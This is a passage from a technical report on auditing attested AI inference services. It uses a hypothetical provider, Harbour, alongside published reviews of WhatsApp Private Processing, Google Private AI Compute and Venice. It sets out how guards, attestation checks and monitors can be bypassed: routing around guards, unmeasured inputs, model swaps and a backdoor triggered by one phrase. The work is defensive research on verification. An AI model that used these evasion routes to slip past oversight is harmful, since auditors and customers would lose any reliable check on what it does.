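Harbour's auditor should ask for an inventory like the one in that last appendix. The auditor could then read each listed program's code to see what its settings can do, and treat any unlisted program that accepts updates as a fault.

Apple also says PCC must not let anyone enlarge privileged access while a server runs, for instance by loading additional software. That rule protects users' data, which is PCC's purpose, but it doesn't require the answers to stay the same. Harbour's auditor would need a further rule, such as one that no run-time setting may select a different model. Apple does treat configuration as a source of risk. It offers up to $50,000 for reports of data disclosed through a deployment or configuration issue, half its maximum for a way to run unattested code.

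The copy of a release that researchers can run on a Mac doesn't show which settings Apple has sent to its own servers, and those settings can matter. In *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026) tested one check on the live service. A device sends the server a long-lived token as proof that it may use PCC, and Apple's published source code verifies the token's signature. When the team overwrote parts of the token with zeros, the server rejected tokens with a wrong challenge or key identifier but accepted one with a zeroed signature.

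Dittmar and colleagues conclude that the check exists but seems inactive. A setting could have turned it off, or Apple could have built the server's software from different source code. Outsiders can't rebuild the software to find out, because PCC's builds aren't reproducible. The immediate harm is small, since a request also needs a valid one-time token and Apple doesn't yet use the long-lived token to limit abuse. Still, Harbour's auditor should send requests that ought to fail, because reading the code can't show which checks are on.

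The guide may not yet describe all of PCC's settings. Apple has promised an update later in 2026 that will cover the servers it uses in Google Cloud. It also plans to give researchers access to live servers in a research mode, though a server in that mode may have different settings from one that handles customers' requests.

### Changes that can't wait

Safety teams may object that they need to change settings within minutes. Cloudflare says its file has to go out frequently and rapidly because attackers change tactics quickly. Suppose someone posts a phrase that makes Harbour's assistant reveal other customers' addresses. The team needs to block the phrase at once, and the auditor may not be available.

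The auditor can approve in advance any change that only tightens a safeguard, including a lower threshold, and the guard can enforce this rule without a new release manifest. The measured guard would accept any threshold up to the audited 0.60 with Harbour's signature alone, but would also require the auditor's signature for anything higher. Harbour could also add banned phrases or switch off a tool without asking the auditor. A fixed ceiling is better than a rule that the threshold may only fall, because a team that has set it too low can return to 0.60 without the auditor.

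A stricter guard can still do harm. During Cloudflare's outage, the older version of its proxy kept running but gave all traffic a bot score of zero, so websites that blocked suspected bots turned away many genuine visitors. Harbour's threshold therefore needs a minimum as well as a maximum.

A dishonest operator could also use the permission selectively. If Harbour banned every question containing the word "refund", the guard would be stricter, but customers with complaints would get no help. Requiring Harbour to log each new rule publicly would expose this, but would also show attackers which phrases Harbour has blocked.

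Tightening a setting in one part of the stack can affect another part. Suppose Harbour's output guard, which can make the model retry, blocks 2% of first attempts at the audited setting and 20% at a stricter one. Up to 20% of customers would then read a later attempt, and the auditor would have seen few of those in testing.

For many settings, nobody can say which direction is tighter. Anthropic's length limit looked like a modest restriction, and it passed several weeks of internal testing before broader tests found the drop. A new guard model is also hard to classify, because it may catch more attacks overall but miss some that the old one blocked.

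Some urgent fixes loosen a safeguard. If a faulty guard model gives ordinary questions a score of 0.7, Harbour has to raise the threshold above the audited limit or stop answering. The measured program could accept an emergency bundle signed only by Harbour, as long as the bundle is in a public log and expires within a day. Customers' programs could detect from its digest that the auditor hadn't approved it, and refuse to connect. Harbour could still issue a new emergency bundle every day, but anyone could see this in the log.

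## How do attestations combine across several services?

A hardware report covers one machine, but a question to Harbour passes through five services that may run on five machines. If the customer's program checks only the inference server, the customer learns nothing about the guards or the system prompt. There are two ways to cover the rest. In client-side verification, the customer's program checks every service itself. In delegated verification, it checks the first service, whose code checks the next one, and so on.

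### Attested connections

Both methods use attested connections, which tie the hardware report to the server's key, as in the chain for Harbour's confidential VM. TLS, the protocol that encrypts ordinary web traffic, normally relies on a certificate showing that an authority has accepted the server's name. With remote attestation over TLS (RA-TLS), the server instead signs its own certificate and puts the hardware report inside it.

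Meta uses RA-TLS in Private Processing, which runs AI features on WhatsApp messages inside confidential VMs. Meta's white paper *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025, updated October 2026) describes how a phone connects.

1. The phone sends a random number in its first message.
2. A program in the confidential VM creates a new key pair for this connection.
3. The program makes a bundle of the random number, AMD's certificates for the processor, and proofs that the digests of the machine's software and other files are in a public log.
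4. The processor signs a report that contains its measurements, a digest of the public key and a digest of the bundle.
5. The program puts the report and the bundle in a certificate and sends it to the phone, which checks every part.

The report's small free field can hold a digest of the bundle, so one signature from the processor covers any number of files. The random number prevents replay. Meta added it after a pre-launch security audit by Trail of Bits. *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (Trail of Bits, 2026) explains that without the number, someone who broke into one machine could have reused its report and keys indefinitely.

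An attested connection doesn't show who owns the machine. In *Security and Privacy Assessment*, a review of the WhatsApp service for the security firm NCC Group, Bakos Lang, Bottinelli and colleagues (2025) note that attestation identifies the software and the kind of hardware the client has reached, but doesn't show that Meta maintains that hardware. This is another reason to check each processor against a list of those in Harbour's fleet.

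### Who does the checking

A client needs more than the five services' reports to verify an answer. For example, a valid report from the output guard shows that an audited output guard is running somewhere, but not that it screened this answer. To show that it handled a particular request, each service would have to sign a receipt with the key from its hardware report.

```
input guard     question 3fa1…   ->  passed
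orchestrator    question 3fa1…   ->  prompt 88d0…
inference       prompt 88d0…     ->  draft 5c27…
output guard    draft 5c27…      ->  released 5c27…
```

The customer's program knows the question and the answer, so it can compute the first and last digests itself and check that the ones in between match. If Harbour skips the output guard, the last receipt is missing. The gateway needs no receipt if it only relays encrypted traffic to the input guard, because it can't read or change the question.

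The program still has to trust that the orchestrator put the customer's question into prompt 88d0, which the customer can't see. It also needs reference values for every service and must update them with each release. The *Attestable Audits* prototype issues something similar for one model in one enclave, but extending it to a chain of services would be new work.

Delegated verification is much simpler for the customer. The input guard's image lists the orchestrators the guard will talk to, and the orchestrator's image has a similar list for the inference server and the output guard. Since the measurement covers the image, a customer who checks the input guard's measurement also checks its list.

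In exchange, the customer has to trust each service to perform its check correctly and to stop if the check fails. The code can be weaker than the design, as in the OpenPcc prototype, whose client apparently compared only one CPU measurement. A flaw in the input guard's check would undo the protection for every machine behind it, and the customer would have no evidence about those machines. Harbour's services should therefore return those machines' reports with the answer, so that an auditor can examine them afterwards.

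### Requests that go round the guard

Harbour could run the audited input guard, with every digest matching, and still send half its traffic straight to the orchestrator. This can affect customers who use Harbour's web page or a partner's app, but not those whose programs connect only to the input guard.

The inference server can close this route by checking its callers. When a program connects, the server requests a hardware report from it too, and drops the connection unless the measurement matches the audited orchestrator's. The orchestrator applies the same rule and accepts questions only from the audited input guard. The inference server can also encrypt each draft it returns with the output guard's key, so that no other program can release it. These rules must all be in measured code, and the auditor should look for other ways in, such as a debugging port.

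When Bakos Lang and colleagues reviewed WhatsApp's service, the orchestrator checked the model machines, but the machines didn't check the orchestrator. The reviewers describe an attacker who connects a hostile program to a model machine, tries to break in, and then reconnects the real orchestrator. They saw limited risk because the model machines keep nothing from one request to the next, although the machines still have to withstand hostile requests.

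This gap matters little for WhatsApp users' privacy, because a phone sends messages only to an orchestrator it has checked. It would matter more for Harbour's audit, because anyone who could reach the model machine directly could get answers that no guard had screened. Meta's updated white paper still describes the connecting side as the one that checks.

The in-toto project has a way of expressing required steps, but for builds. A project's owner signs a layout, a file that lists each step, the keys that may sign for it, and how the files of one step must match those of the next. For Harbour's inference image, it might look like this:

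```
step: build      signer: release workflow   makes inference/image
step: scan       signer: security team      takes the image from build
step: sign-off   signer: auditor            takes the image from scan
```

Whoever performs a step signs a record of its input and output files. If nobody scanned the image, verification fails because the scan record is missing.

A verifier uses a layout once, to check a finished file before anyone installs the software, so a layout can't stop a live request from skipping the input guard. The receipts above apply the same idea to individual requests, but they would need rules that a layout doesn't have, such as how to handle a second or third draft when an output guard makes the model try again.

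### Versions that nobody tested together

Harbour updates its services one machine at a time, so old and new versions run side by side during an update. With two versions of each of five services, there are 2⁵ = 32 combinations, and the auditor may have tested only one. If half of each service's machines run the new version and requests are routed at random, on average 30 out of 32 requests pass through a mix of old and new versions. Even if only a tenth of the machines run the new version, about 41% do.

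Parts that work separately can still fail when combined. Suppose a new system prompt tells the model to put special marks around customers' addresses, and a new output guard deletes whatever is between the marks. If the new prompt runs with the old guard, the addresses reach the reader.

Signing each service's artifacts separately doesn't prevent a deployment from mixing artifacts from different releases. The same is true of the images that an admission controller checks. One signed manifest for the whole release prevents this mixing if the services enforce it.

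| | Auditor signs each service | Auditor signs the whole release |
|---|---|---|
| Signatures for two versions of five services | 10 | One for each approved combination |
| Combinations that pass the checks | 32 | Only the approved ones |
| To update one service, Harbour | Replaces that service | Gets a new manifest signed and loads it everywhere |

To enforce the manifest, each service loads it after starting, checks the auditor's signature, and puts the manifest's digest, 7d20c4ee, in the free field of its hardware report. It then communicates only with services that report the same digest. The digest can't go into the measurement if the manifest lists the measurements, because each value would depend on the other.

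Under this rule, Harbour has to run a complete new set of services beside the old one during an update. Reloading the weights would take the most resources, but Harbour can avoid it if the inference server's lines are the same in both manifests. The server can then load both manifests and keep the two groups of connections separate.

If Harbour needs to update its services independently, the auditor can test more combinations. Six well-chosen combinations cover every pairing of versions between any two of the five services, though a fault that needs three particular versions at once could still go undetected. Updating the services in a fixed order also helps, because only six combinations can then occur, four of which mix old and new versions.

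### WhatsApp's pipeline

Private Processing is a working example of delegated verification. In the version that Bakos Lang and colleagues reviewed, an orchestrator, a summarizing model and an output guard ran in separate confidential VMs. The summarizer was Llama 3 8B Instruct, and the output guard was a private Meta model that checked whether summaries met the company's standards. Each model had its own NVIDIA H100 GPU. The October 2026 white paper describes a more general design with any number of models behind the orchestrator.

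A request to summarize a chat works as follows.

1. The phone gets an anonymous credential from Meta, which shows that it runs a genuine WhatsApp client without identifying the user.
2. It sends its request through a relay that the network company Fastly operates. Fastly hides the phone's internet address from Meta but can't read the request.
3. Meta's gateway checks the credential and picks a machine without knowing who is asking.
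4. The phone and the orchestrator on that machine set up an attested connection through the relay and the gateway.
5. The orchestrator opens attested connections to the models and collects their results.
6. The orchestrator sends the answer back, encrypted so that only the phone can read it.

Meta submits the digest of each part to a log that Cloudflare keeps, so in step 4 the phone checks for Cloudflare's signature on each digest. Each kind of part has its own section of the log, called a namespace, and the phone rejects a machine whose proofs come from the wrong one. This stops a model server from posing as an orchestrator. Meta lists twelve namespaces, ten of them for parts of the service itself.

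| Orchestrator | Model server |
|---|---|
| Base machine image | Base machine image |
| Container | Container |
| Prompts | Model |
| Thresholds for integrity checks | Compiled GPU programs |
| Integrity database | |
| List of trending topics | |

The other two hold the list of revoked parts and the certificates of Meta's processors. The ten include a cache of compiled programs and a set of thresholds, which are kinds of files that ordinary provenance does not cover.

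The phone influences how the orchestrator checks the model servers, but doesn't check them itself. Each request includes the current time, the oldest security-patch level that the phone accepts, and the log keys that it trusts. The orchestrator combines these with its own rules and applies the stricter value of each to the model servers. A customer's program could impose its requirements on Harbour's services in the same way. Users can also turn on reports that record hardware evidence for every confidential VM that processed their data, but these are available only after the processing.

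An auditor could have trouble tying answers to one audited release. The phone accepts any logged version that hasn't expired or been revoked, and a machine image stays valid for weeks and a model for months. Meta publishes each part separately and describes no manifest for the whole set. If two versions of each of the ten parts were valid at once, the phone would accept any of 1,024 combinations. Old and new machines do overlap during updates.

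The log is also weaker than Sigstore's. Meta says in a footnote that the log isn't built on a Merkle tree, the structure of linked digests that makes removed entries detectable. Cloudflare numbers its signatures in sequence, so a missing number would suggest a removed entry, but users mostly rely on Cloudflare to keep the record honestly.

Because Meta keeps the models and system prompts private, outsiders can't test how well the guard works, though they can see that its digest hasn't changed. Reuters' *Meta to launch 'Incognito Chat' for private AI conversations on WhatsApp* (2026) reports that a new chat feature with built-in guardrails uses the same system, which makes this problem more pressing. Meta can't read those conversations, so it can't review them later to see whether the guardrails worked.

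### Standards for combined evidence

RFC 9334, the IETF's 2023 architecture for hardware attestation, covers composite devices, whose parts each produce evidence, such as a server with a CPU and several GPUs. One part, the lead attester, collects the evidence from the others and passes it on. The document defines roles but no file format.

RFC 9711, which the IETF published in 2025, defines the entity attestation token, a signed set of claims that can contain tokens from other parts of a system. Harbour's orchestrator could put the inference server's token inside its own, so a customer would receive a single object. Another proposal, still a draft in 2025, would standardize attestation results, the verdicts that verifiers produce. It would grade features such as a machine's hardware, programs and configuration on a common scale.

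Work on combining evidence is less settled. The IETF's *RATS Many-Verifiers* (2026), a working-group draft from May, describes how several verifiers can jointly evaluate a complex system, for instance when one can check the CPU's evidence and another the GPU's. It covers only how the verifiers are arranged, not data formats. An individual draft submitted to the IETF would bundle signed measurements from a machine's devices into one token, in a way that lets even an untrusted program collect them. Birkholz, Deshpande and Fossati (2026) set out to clarify what counts as a composite in *Taxonomy of Composite Attesters*, but by August the draft contained only a pointer to the working group's wiki.

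Spoczynski and Melara wrote in 2025 that current systems can't attest to a combination of models, adapters and prompts while still letting a verifier check each part efficiently. Meta's bundle nearly does this for one machine, since each file has its own proof and one hardware report covers them all. Attesting to a chain of machines in a required order is harder, and the proposed bundled token covers only a single platform. Harbour would have to write its own rules for the order of its services and for refusing versions from another release.

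### A link with no hardware report

Many services depend on a third-party API whose operator provides no hardware attestation report. An ordinary TLS connection to the API verifies the server's name but not the software it runs. The orchestrator can record the requests it sends and the responses it receives, but the chain of evidence does not extend to the software behind the API.

WhatsApp has such a link. When a question needs recent information, a model inside the confidential VM writes a search query, which leaves the VM in plain text and passes through Meta's ordinary servers to a search company. Meta limits each query to 100 characters and each prompt to five queries, shows users the exact text, and lets them turn search off. These measures reduce what leaks out but do little to secure the search results, which feed into the answer even though nobody can attest to how the search company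 chose them.

If Harbour used a vendor's interface for the model, the auditor could no longer tie any answer to particular weights. If it used one for the input guard, a "passed" verdict could come from the audited guard, a cheaper one, or a program that passes everything. If Harbour also kept its own measured guard and blocked any question that either guard rejected, the vendor could make Harbour stricter than the audited release, but not more permissive.

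The auditor should list the vendor's interface in the manifest as unattested, with the date of the last test. The auditor should also keep sending it test questions through the same account that carries customers' traffic, so the vendor can't easily single them out.

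## What did security reviews of attested inference services find?

Two outside teams reviewed WhatsApp's Private Processing, an AI service that relies on hardware attestation, before Meta launched it. They found several ways for someone inside Meta to run different code, or an outdated version, on a machine that still passed the phone's checks. Meta fixed most of them. In August 2026, a developer reported similar gaps at Venice, which sells access to AI models.

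### Trail of Bits on WhatsApp

Six consultants from the security firm Trail of Bits reviewed WhatsApp's Private Processing service in February 2025, with access to its source code and running machines. *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) reports 28 issues, eight of them high severity. The reviewers assumed that attackers might work at Meta and have physical access to the servers, much like the dishonest operator that Harbour's auditor has to consider.

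By the final report in August 2025, Meta had resolved 16 issues, including six of the eight most serious, and partly resolved four. Trail of Bits, which discussed the review in an April 2026 post, says Meta chose not to fix the other eight, none of which was above low severity. The reviewers didn't attempt physical attacks or study the open-source Llama software in depth, so the review covers the protections around the models better than the programs that compute the answers.

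Two of the high-severity issues involved inputs that the measurement didn't cover. In one of them, the host gave each confidential VM a virtual disk at startup with settings, certificates and log proofs, and one file on the disk set environment variables. An engineer with access to the host could have put hostile code on the disk and set the Linux variable that makes a program load extra code before its own. The phone would still have received the approved measurement. Meta now accepts only values made of letters, digits and a few symbols, and rejects the dangerous variables.

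The other unmeasured input was a set of tables that describe a computer's hardware to its operating system and can contain small programs. A virtual machine gets these tables from the hypervisor, the host software that runs it, which a confidential VM isn't supposed to trust. The reviewers wrote a table for a fake device, and when the VM started, the device wrote a value of their choice into the VM's memory. Meta built a new bootloader (the program that starts the operating system) that verifies the tables. Trail of Bits says tampering with them now changes the measurement.

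### Genuine reports that proved too little

The phone also accepted hardware reports that it should have refused. Hess and colleagues describe an attack in which an engineer buys an ordinary AMD processor, starts the genuine WhatsApp image on it, and attacks its memory to extract the private key for one report. The engineer then installs a machine in Meta's network that sends this report to every phone and copies the messages. Meta fixed this by having phones send a random number with each connection.

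AMD patches the firmware on its processors when researchers find flaws. The phone read the firmware's patch level from the hardware report, which the firmware itself had written, so compromised old firmware could report a current patch level. AMD's certificate for the processor's signing key also records the patch level, and old firmware can't use the key for a newer level. The phone now compares the two patch levels and enforces a minimum.

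The phone also didn't check whose processor had signed the report. Signing keys from compromised AMD processors are freely available online, and the phone would have accepted a report signed with any of them. Meta now publishes the identities of its processors in an external log, and Hess and colleagues count this issue as partly resolved. Meta plans to add cryptographic proof of each host's identity.

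Another high-severity finding was that the model machines didn't verify the reports from their NVIDIA GPUs. Meta resolved this issue, but the team recommended a separate review of GPU attestation once Meta had finished building it.

### Files that passed as approved

At the time of the review, phones didn't check which section of Cloudflare's log a proof came from. An engineer could have logged a malicious image in a test section that nobody monitored, and phones would have accepted it. Proofs also never expired, so phones would have kept accepting an old image with a known flaw. Meta fixed both problems.

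A third weakness is in how Meta computed digests for folders of model weights or prompts. It used the contents of the files, in alphabetical order of their names, but left out the names. If a folder holds one prompt for long conversations and another for short ones, somebody could rename the files without changing their order, so that the short prompt takes the place of the long one and the digest stays the same. An OMS signature would catch this because it lists each file's path. Hess and colleagues call the issue resolved in their summary but unresolved on its own page, where Meta says it is still considering longer-term fixes.

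The servers loaded models from pickle files, a Python format that can contain code that runs when the file is opened. The log recorded the model's digest, but only reviewers under a confidentiality agreement could read the file, and attackers can hide such code well. The renaming trick could also have put a spare file that reviewers ignored in the model's place. The team recommended a loading mode that accepts only weights, or a safer format such as safetensors. The team marks the issue as resolved, and Meta says its private files can't run unmeasured code.

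The other high-severity issue that Meta only partly resolved was that outsiders couldn't rebuild the machine image from source. Someone at Meta compiled the bootloader by hand, and deployment fetched it from internal storage. Hess and colleagues imagine a developer who replaces it with a version that compares only the first 4 bytes of each 32-byte digest. The machine would behave normally in tests, and its new measurement would enter the log along with a legitimate update. Since 4 bytes have only about 4.3 billion possible values, the developer could keep generating hostile start-up files until one matched those 4 bytes.

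Meta has since set up automatic builds and checks their provenance. That makes it harder for a single employee to swap a file, but outsiders still depend on Meta's account of its own builds. The team had also recommended that engineers from two separate teams approve each log entry.

### NCC Group on WhatsApp and Google

NCC Group spent 115 person-days on the WhatsApp service in the first half of 2025, mostly reading source code. Bakos Lang and colleagues examined the log proofs for machine images and prompts, the bootloader, the system-prompt templates and the choice of models. They reported 21 findings. Meta fixed 16, left one low-risk finding open because of planned development, and accepted the risk of the other four.

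The NCC team also found that old images never expired. It reported one serious problem that Trail of Bits did not list. The VM enabled any network card the hypervisor offered, which could have let private data leak. The two skilled teams reviewed much the same code but produced different lists of flaws, so there may be more that neither found.

The reviews also differed on physical attacks. Bakos Lang and colleagues thought such attacks were unlikely if Meta checked that each processor belonged to it, while Trail of Bits recommended tamper-evident protection for the servers. Academic teams demonstrated inexpensive physical attacks in 2025, which supports Trail of Bits' more cautious view.

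NCC Group concluded that fully verifiable transparency would require every file to be open source and covered by attestation. Until then, users have to trust Meta not to hide malicious behaviour in the closed parts, to guard its signing keys, and not to collude with Cloudflare or Fastly.

Another NCC team reviewed Google's Private AI Compute, which handles AI requests that are too demanding for a phone. *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025) describes 100 person-days of work between April and September 2025. The team rated its most notable findings as low-risk or hard to exploit. The scope excluded the AMD-based platform that protects the machines, so the review doesn't show whether Google's machines had unmeasured inputs like those at WhatsApp.

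In Google's design, the phone encrypts its request so that only a key held in Google's key store can decrypt it. The key store decrypts only for a server that Borg Prime, the system that manages tasks across Google's network, has approved after checking its hardware report. Google therefore verifies its own servers. Anderson and colleagues conclude that users have strong protection from a rogue employee, but that Google as a whole could still expose their data. They consider this unavoidable because Google also designs the chips that process the data.

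An auditor has the same difficulty because Google could also approve a different model server. Google publishes digests of the server programs in a ledger before using them and plans to let outside experts inspect the hardware evidence.

The team also noticed a weakness in the open-source library that Google uses for attested connections. One function returned success even if no hardware evidence had passed verification. This shouldn't happen in normal use, but the team advised Google to make the function return a failure in that case.

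### Bednar on Venice

The evidence on Venice is thinner, because it comes from one outsider who spent a few days on the work with help from AI models. Bednar (2026), in *Hardware attestation for end-to-end encrypted AI inference*, examined the service while improving a program he wrote for its customers. The program encrypts each prompt for a gateway, which runs in a confidential VM that Phala operates. The gateway decrypts the prompt, checks a second machine's hardware report, and passes the prompt on towards a GPU server. Bednar could verify the evidence as far as that second machine.

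The gateway compiles its code when it starts, using a cache that survives restarts. Its measurement identifies the source revision, but not the cache or the compiled program, so anyone who could change the cache might be able to change what runs. The gateway also uses a development version of its operating-system image that Phala hasn't published, so nobody outside Phala can rebuild it.

The start-up script can install a key that lets someone log in as administrator and read every prompt that passes through the gateway. Bednar, in a summary posted as Juraj (2026), explains that the hardware report doesn't show whether anyone has installed one.

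If the next machine fails its check, the gateway records the failure in a signed receipt and sends the prompt anyway. Phala advertises that its gateway can refuse to continue when proof is missing, but this option was off on Venice's route. When Bednar's program tried to turn it on, Venice's interface rejected the request. The receipt also omits the random number that the gateway sent to the next machine, so a customer can't rule out that the machine sent an old report.

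None of the reports measures the software on the GPU server or the model's weights. Bednar treats the weights as the lesser problem, because a swapped model gives worse answers but doesn't leak the prompt. Harbour's auditor would consider the weights the greater problem, because the audit is about which model answers.

Neither of Bednar's accounts includes a response from Venice or Phala. Venice says in its documentation that the enclave protects the weights during inference, but customers can't tell from this promise of secrecy which weights they are getting.

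Other evidence supports parts of his account. Andrew Miller's dashboard *Is private inference real yet?* tests several such services every day. In May 2026 it listed Phala models at another provider, RedPill, as running on development images that allowed operators to log in. It also records that on 5 May a customer-side program detected a model swap at a third provider, NEAR AI, where a request for DeepSeek-V3.1 had gone to Qwen3.5-122B. The program compared model names, so it would have missed a swap that kept the name.

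### Which links broke

The table sorts the findings that bear on an audited release by the five links between reviewed code and a customer's answer.

| Link | Finding | Service | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source to build | Hand-compiled bootloader that outsiders couldn't rebuild | WhatsApp | Partly fixed |
| Source to build | Code compiled at start-up with an unmeasured cache | Venice | No fix reported |
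| Build to file | One engineer could replace the stored bootloader | WhatsApp | Provenance checks added |
| File to approved release | Approval of old images never expired | WhatsApp | Fixed |
| File to approved release | Phones accepted images from a test log | WhatsApp | Fixed |
| File to approved release | Folder digests left out file names | WhatsApp | Open |
| Approved release to started process | Unmeasured environment variables | WhatsApp | Fixed |
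| Approved release to started process | Unmeasured hardware tables | WhatsApp | Fixed |
| Approved release to started process | Reusable hardware reports | WhatsApp | Fixed |
| Approved release to started process | Patch level taken on the firmware's word | WhatsApp | Fixed |
| Approved release to started process | Reports accepted from anyone's processor | WhatsApp | Partly fixed |
| Approved release to started process | GPU reports not verified | WhatsApp | Fixed |
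| Approved release to started process | Connection check could succeed without evidence | Google | Change recommended |
| Approved release to started process | Possible administrator login that the report doesn't reveal | Venice | No fix reported |
| Approved release to started process | Failed checks recorded but not enforced | Venice | No fix reported |
| Approved release to started process | Serving software and weights unmeasured | Venice | No fix reported |
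| Started process to behaviour | Model files could run hidden code | WhatsApp | Fixed |

Most of the failures occurred at the fourth link, where a machine starts and someone decides whether to trust it. Signatures and digests usually worked as designed, but either the host could supply something that no digest covered, or a program didn't act on the evidence. If Harbour had these flaws, an auditor who compared only digests and measurements would have missed most of them.

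The single entry at the fifth link is not reassuring, because none of the reviewers set out to test whether the answers customers received matched those of an audited model. The reviews also can't show how common any of these flaws are. Two of them covered the same service, and companies that pay for a review and publish it may be more careful than others. Each review describes the code at one moment, and Meta was still developing its service when it was reviewed.

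Trail of Bits says negative testing, which checks how a system responds when a component misbehaves, could have caught many of the issues. Harbour's auditor could start the inference server with an extra environment variable, which should either change the measurement or stop the server. The auditor could also replay yesterday's hardware report, present a report from a processor outside Harbour's fleet, and make the inference server fail the orchestrator's check. Each of these should end the connection before any prompt leaves, rather than produce a warning in a receipt afterward, as at Venice.

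## What do these records leave unproven about behaviour at run time?

Suppose Harbour had none of the flaws that the security reviewers found, and every earlier link held. When a customer's program connects to the inference server, it can then establish that:

- a genuine processor from Harbour's fleet started a machine with the measurement e52a
- that machine was running when the program sent its random number, and it holds the private key for the connection
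- the software came from the audited build, and every block of weights that the server has read matched the audited digest

These records show which bytes a particular machine loaded and that it was still running at a particular moment. They don't show whether the approved code has a flaw, whether it gives the same answer when asked the same question twice, or how it handles questions the auditor didn't ask.

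### Flaws in approved code

An attacker who finds a flaw in a signed and measured server can make it do things nobody approved. Inference engines often run as several processes that exchange messages. In 2025, security researchers found that several engines, including vLLM and SGLang, decoded some of these messages with pickle, a Python format that can contain code. Anyone who could reach the right network port could run their own code inside the server. Attackers could exploit other flaws with only a crafted request, because engines also decode images and other data from strangers.

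If an attacker used such a flaw on Harbour's inference server, the hostile code would sit in the memory of a process that started correctly, and the processor would still report e52a. The code might also be able to read the connection's private key. Customers' checks would keep passing while the code copied their questions or rewrote the answers.

Linux's Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA) also takes measurements after start-up. Under a typical policy, the kernel computes the digest of each program and library before it runs, adds it to a list, and updates a register in a security chip or its virtual equivalent. Keylime, an open-source tool, regularly checks that this list matches the chip's signed report and that every digest on it is approved. If an attacker downloaded a program to Harbour's server and ran it, Keylime could raise an alert within seconds.

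IMA records files, so it misses code that an attacker injects into a running process. It also misses GPU programs that the server compiles in memory, and Python scripts if the policy covers only files that the kernel executes.

Event-tracing tools such as Falco and Tetragon instead attach small programs to the kernel and record when a process starts another program, opens a file or makes a network connection. Harbour's inference server should never open a command shell, so an alert on that would catch many break-ins. It wouldn't catch hostile code that stays inside the server and changes answers before they leave through the usual connection. Harbour could also loosen the rules, so the auditor needs the rules to be part of the measured image and the alerts to go somewhere Harbour can't edit them.

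### The same code, different answers

In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reported that a large Qwen model gave 80 different answers when sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times. The temperature was zero, so the model should always have picked the most likely token. The most common answer appeared 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

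The same request can get different answers because a server processes waiting requests in batches, and the batch size varies. GPU libraries divide the arithmetic differently for different batch sizes, which changes the order in which they add numbers, and so the rounding. A customer's answer can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service. A common explanation is that a GPU's cores finish in an unpredictable order, but the lab found that this isn't the cause, because the same batch of requests gives the same result every time.

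The fix is to divide the work the same way whatever the load. For example, a library adding up 1,000 values might use four parts of 250 for one batch and a different split for another. The lab's version always uses parts of 256, which gives three full parts and one of 232. With these changes, all 1,000 answers were identical.

The fix slowed the server. A test of 1,000 short requests to a smaller Qwen model took 26 seconds with ordinary vLLM, 55 seconds with the first fixed version and 42 seconds with an improved one. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34.35% for SGLang's version, compared with 61.5% for the lab's. *Vosti* (2026) formally verifies a deterministic engine, under stated assumptions about its GPU programs. It also reports that vLLM, SGLang and DeepSeek have added related modes to production software.

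The lab's fix works only while the hardware and software stay the same. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that changing the number or version of GPUs can also change responses, and that in reasoning models a small rounding difference early on can lead to a different chain of thought.

Harbour's auditor needs to ask each question many times. If a harmful continuation appeared as rarely as "New York City" did, a single test would miss it 99.2% of the time, and the auditor would need about 370 tests for a 95% chance of seeing it. Those tests would also need to run alongside a realistic mix of other traffic, because repeating them on an idle machine could produce the same batch, and the same answer, every time.

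### Questions nobody tested

If the digests match, the auditor's results also apply to the system serving customers, apart from variation due to load and hardware, but they still cover only what the auditor tested.

Suppose Harbour's assistant passed all 3,000 test questions. If customers' questions were a random draw from the same pool, the auditor could say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. A service that answers 200,000 questions a month could still fail up to about 200 times a month. Attackers also don't choose questions at random, and a backdoor that reacts only to one phrase would pass every test that omits it.

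### Re-running a sample of answers

An auditor can check the computation itself by repeating some of it on a trusted machine. This can be useful even when nobody is cheating. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites Moonshot AI's comparison of companies serving its open Kimi K2 model, in which some vendors' tool calls reached only 61% to 72% similarity to a reference version.

Exact comparison is the simplest approach, but it needs a deterministic engine. *EigenAI* (2026) argues that even one bit of drift makes it impossible to tell an honest disagreement from a dishonest one. Token-DiFR, one of the two methods in *DiFR*, tolerates small differences. It relies on how vLLM picks tokens, by adding random noise to each candidate's score and taking the highest total. If Harbour and the auditor agree on the seed that generates the noise, the choice is nearly fixed.

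Suppose the auditor's copy gives "Tuesday" a total of 5.4, "Monday" 5.3 and "Friday" 1.3. If Harbour's answer contains "Monday", the gap from the highest total is 0.1, which rounding might explain. If it contains "Friday", the gap is 4.1, which needs another explanation. The auditor averages these gaps over many tokens.

In the team's tests, over 98% of tokens matched exactly. The method separated a 4-bit model from the 16-bit original almost perfectly within 300 tokens, at a 1% false-alarm rate. Smaller changes, such as storing the model's working memory at 8-bit precision, took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. Results were weaker on one Qwen model when the honest machines had different GPUs. The standard score couldn't reliably detect a temperature of 1.1 in place of 1.0 in that setup, although scores that give more weight to rare large gaps did better.

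The auditor's test is most sensitive when it uses the same GPU type and engine as Harbour, but then both machines may share a bug. A fault like the XLA compiler bug at Anthropic could make both produce the same wrong token, so an occasional run on different hardware is worth the extra noise.

Other methods compare the model's internal values instead of its tokens. *TOPLOC* has the provider save a fingerprint of the strongest values in the final layer, using 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, and reports no false positives or negatives in its tests. Karvonen and colleagues found that TOPLOC doesn't detect small changes such as quantization with its single fixed threshold, but works well with a threshold calibrated for each model. Their fingerprint, Activation-DiFR, detected 4-bit quantization from two tokens and sent 25% to 75% less data.

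Fingerprints don't show how the provider chose the words. Harbour could write any text, run the audited model over it, and record a correct fingerprint. This would save no computing power, but customers would read text that the model did not generate. Token-DiFR catches this because it checks each word choice against the seed.

A model can read a finished answer three to five times as fast as it can write one, so checking 1% of Harbour's answers by re-running them would take roughly 0.2% to 0.3% of the computing power Harbour uses to produce them all. If Harbour sent 5% of its requests to a cheaper model, a random sample of 100 answers would include at least one answer from that model 99.4% of the time, although an answer has to be long enough to judge. The sample should come from customers' own records, because Harbour could regenerate a suspicious answer before handing it over.

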